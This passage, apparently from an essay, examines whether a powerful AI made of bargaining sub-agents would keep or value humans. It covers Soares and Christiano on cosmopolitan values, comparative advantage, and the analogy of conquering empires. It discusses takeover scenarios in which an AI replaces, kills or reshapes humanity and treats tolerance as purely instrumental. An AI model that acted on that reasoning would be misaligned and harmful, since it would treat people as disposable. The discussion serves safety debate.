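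A king might welcome foreign merchants because they pay customs duties. He gives them no say in the government, doesn't care what becomes of them, and would expel them if trade declined. The coalition that rules his kingdom is closed despite his open policy toward merchants. The mathematical mind that Anna Salamon describes is in much the same position. It tolerates its researchers' other interests because supervision would take too many resources.

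A hermit may care deeply about every living creature and belong to no coalition. Similarly, an artificial mind with no sub-agents to bargain over its goals could have a single fixed goal, that minds of every kind should flourish. It would value other minds more reliably than the king does, and it would never need to adopt a new goal.

The argument from goals that seek understanding is about the first two senses. If it worked, it would show that letting others in serves a mind's existing goals, but it would give no reason to care about the newcomers or about anyone outside the mind.

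### Whether a powerful AI would keep humans as partners

Some people who describe strong minds as open coalitions conclude that a powerful AI would keep humans around to benefit from their creativity. Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why this doesn't follow. First, humans are very different from the goals inside an AI, so an argument about how those goals treat each other doesn't cover humans. Second, humans are "visibly messy and undesirable trade partners". Even if an AI wanted partners, they would be nowhere near the safest, most useful or easiest to negotiate with.

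An economist might object that a very capable trader can gain by dealing with a much less capable one. Suppose that in a day an AI can write 100 programs or grow 100 sacks of grain, while a farmer can write one program or grow ten sacks. The AI gives up one program for each sack it grows. If it trades five programs for the farmer's ten sacks, it ends up with five more programs than if it had grown the grain itself, and the farmer gets programs that would have taken him five days to write.

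This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it means the AI does better by trading with the farmer than by leaving him alone. But the AI might also be able to replace him. If it could grow 50 sacks a day with a machine on his field, and had to give up writing ten programs a day to do so, taking the field would save it 40 programs a day instead of five. Human workers rarely face this problem because nobody can build a more productive replacement for them, and because the law protects their property.

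Ngo is more hopeful in *Coalitional agency*. He anticipates the objection that bargains like those among human coalitions break down once some agents are much more intelligent than humans, and answers that greater intelligence makes many more mutually beneficial bargains possible. He says he can usually fulfil the wishes of his younger selves without giving up much, and he hopes that AIs will do the same for humans, but he warns against "wishful thinking about this".

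The warning is justified, because even if keeping humanity comfortable took only a trillionth of its resources, an AI with no interest in our comfort would prefer to use that fraction on something else. An adult who builds the treehouse she wanted as a child does it because she regards the child as herself, but an AI might regard humans as its makers, its early rivals or just something that was there before it.

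Ngo also suggests that humans might affect the bargaining inside an AI. A sub-agent that shares human aims could gain influence over the others because it could warn humans about them, even if it never did. This gives the other sub-agents a reason to compromise, but only while humans can still act on a warning.

### Valuing everyone and being valued by everyone

An AI that cared about other minds for their own sake would care about humans even if they weren't useful to it. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that we can't expect an AI to develop this attitude on its own.

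Soares wrote the post because people who hear that AI should share our values often ask what is so special about human values. He replies that he doesn't want to fill the universe with human tastes. He likes vanilla ice cream, but he wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to have whatever they desire, however alien. If strange artificial minds filled the future with kinds of fun he could barely understand, he would count that as a win.

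But this wish for others to flourish is itself a human value. We may be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her fond of us. Soares says the wish is "written in our hearts", and that nothing in the universe guarantees other minds will have it. To him, people who accuse him of favouring humans often seem to assume that any intelligent mind would share their wish for every kind of mind to flourish.

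Soares's logical point is correct. A value can concern every mind without every mind holding it, just as a woman who wants everyone to have a holiday can't conclude that everyone wants one for her. He also believes that we are not on course to build AIs with these values, and expects a bleak future if we don't. This is a prediction about how AI will develop, and he says in the post that he won't spend much time arguing for it.

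### How much kindness to expect

In the comments, Paul Christiano accepts that cosmopolitan values don't arise by default. He objects to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would simply kill them, though he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He points out that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. He thinks we would collectively devote much more than a millionth of our resources to respecting the wishes of whatever weak agents exist, and even a far smaller share of an AI's resources might be enough for us.

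The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has listed about ten things that helped make humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky infers that other minds are unlikely to follow a similar route. Christiano thinks the list suggests the opposite, because each item seems to contribute some kindness on its own. Suppose another mind had a 20 per cent chance of having an equivalent of each item, independently of the others. If any one were enough, the mind would have an 89 per cent chance of being at least slightly kind. If it needed all ten, the chance would be about one in ten million. Neither side has shown which case is closer to the truth, but human kindness doesn't seem to have required every item at once.

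Christiano also argues that a mind with many diverse preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind. Picturing a mind as a coalition could support his argument. If each sub-agent independently had a one in a thousand chance of caring about weak creatures, a mind with a thousand sub-agents would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that cared. If one did, a contract that guaranteed every member a share would leave some resources for us. But if one training process shaped all the sub-agents, they might all lack kindness for the same reason. A kind sub-agent could also lose its influence in an auction to more single-minded rivals.

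Soares doubts that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend the money helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that "helped" us in the same way might turn us into something we would hate to become. Christiano replies that most people would consult the creatures they were helping and stop if the creatures objected. Soares says the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans and alter them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

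Other readers also had doubts. One hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would be quite content with a future without any chickens. Another asked why an AI that was slightly kind might not also be slightly cruel, and enjoy an enemy's suffering, for example. Christiano answered that he was disputing only the claim that an AI would be indifferent. That limits how reassuring his argument can be, because an AI that cared about us in the wrong way could be worse than one that didn't care at all.

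One reply to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* suggests that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among many parties and benefited from helping each other. People then came to value helping for its own sake, as a retired soldier may keep making his bed every morning. Training AIs among other agents, in situations that reward cooperation, might produce some of the same concern for others. But it might instead produce AIs that cooperate only for their own benefit, like the king who welcomes merchants. An AI that could predict when cooperation would benefit it would have less need for a general habit of helping.

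In the reply closest to the argument for open coalitions, a reader imagines an AI built from many specialists that compete and cooperate like firms in an economy. The specialists might eventually adopt a constitution that made preserving their own diversity a goal in itself. If this turned out to be the easiest way to build general intelligence, the reader thinks, cosmopolitanism would be "free after all". But a constitution may protect only its members. In ancient Athens, a large body of citizens shared power and kept slaves. The specialists might likewise respect one another's rights while being indifferent to ours.

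### Whether tolerant coalitions win

Competition might favour tolerant minds even if few minds start out tolerant. A reader of *Coalitional agency* supports this with the example of the Persian and Roman empires, which respected the religions and customs of many of the peoples they ruled. The reader sees these empires as skilled builders of coalitions that often protected a community's way of life better than independence would have. The reader also expects well-organised coalitions to detect anyone who seeks too much power and destroy them early, and expects this tendency to strengthen among more intelligent agents.

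A note to the comment adds the condition "if you surrendered!" Suppose a city produces 100 and an empire would have to spend 30 to conquer it, leaving the empire with 70. If the empire instead lets the city keep its temples, its laws and a fifth of what it produces, it gets 80 without a war, so it is better off being tolerant. But if the empire would have to spend only 5 on conquest, war would leave it with 95, and it has no reason to let the city keep more than 5. Under these assumptions, the city can expect to keep at most what the empire would have to spend to defeat it.

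Surrender didn't always bring safety. Carthage handed over its weapons to Rome in 149 BCE. Rome then ordered the citizens to abandon their city, and destroyed it when they refused.

Conquest can also succeed where we would expect defensive coalitions to stop it. *Don't come around here no more* recounts how the king of Qin defeated the last of the other independent states in 221 BCE, after more than 250 years of struggle for domination, and became China's first emperor. His dynasty fell within about fifteen years, which might count in favour of tolerance, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the country. Desierto and Koyama, in *Feudal Political Economy*, treat medieval realms as coalitions that lords could form by bargaining or by conquest, and whose members could rebel. A large realm may therefore be a successful coalition even if it did not win its members over by tolerance.

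How much power an empire should share also depends on its circumstances. Zheng (2015) models a ruler who decides how much power to give the army, which can use it to defend the empire or to seize the throne. The best choice depends on how warlike and how wealthy the neighbouring peoples are, and Zheng suggests this may explain why Rome delegated power to its army while China kept it with the emperor. Other empires with different arrangements also lasted for centuries, so two examples of tolerant empires can't establish a general rule.

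Empires such as Rome and Persia are an even weaker guide to how a powerful AI would treat people. They needed taxes and soldiers from their subjects, and a revolt could seriously harm them. If an AI needed nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no losses, it would gain almost nothing by tolerating them. The reader who proposed the comparison also gives no guarantee that a superintelligent coalition would respect human values any more than we respect those of ants.
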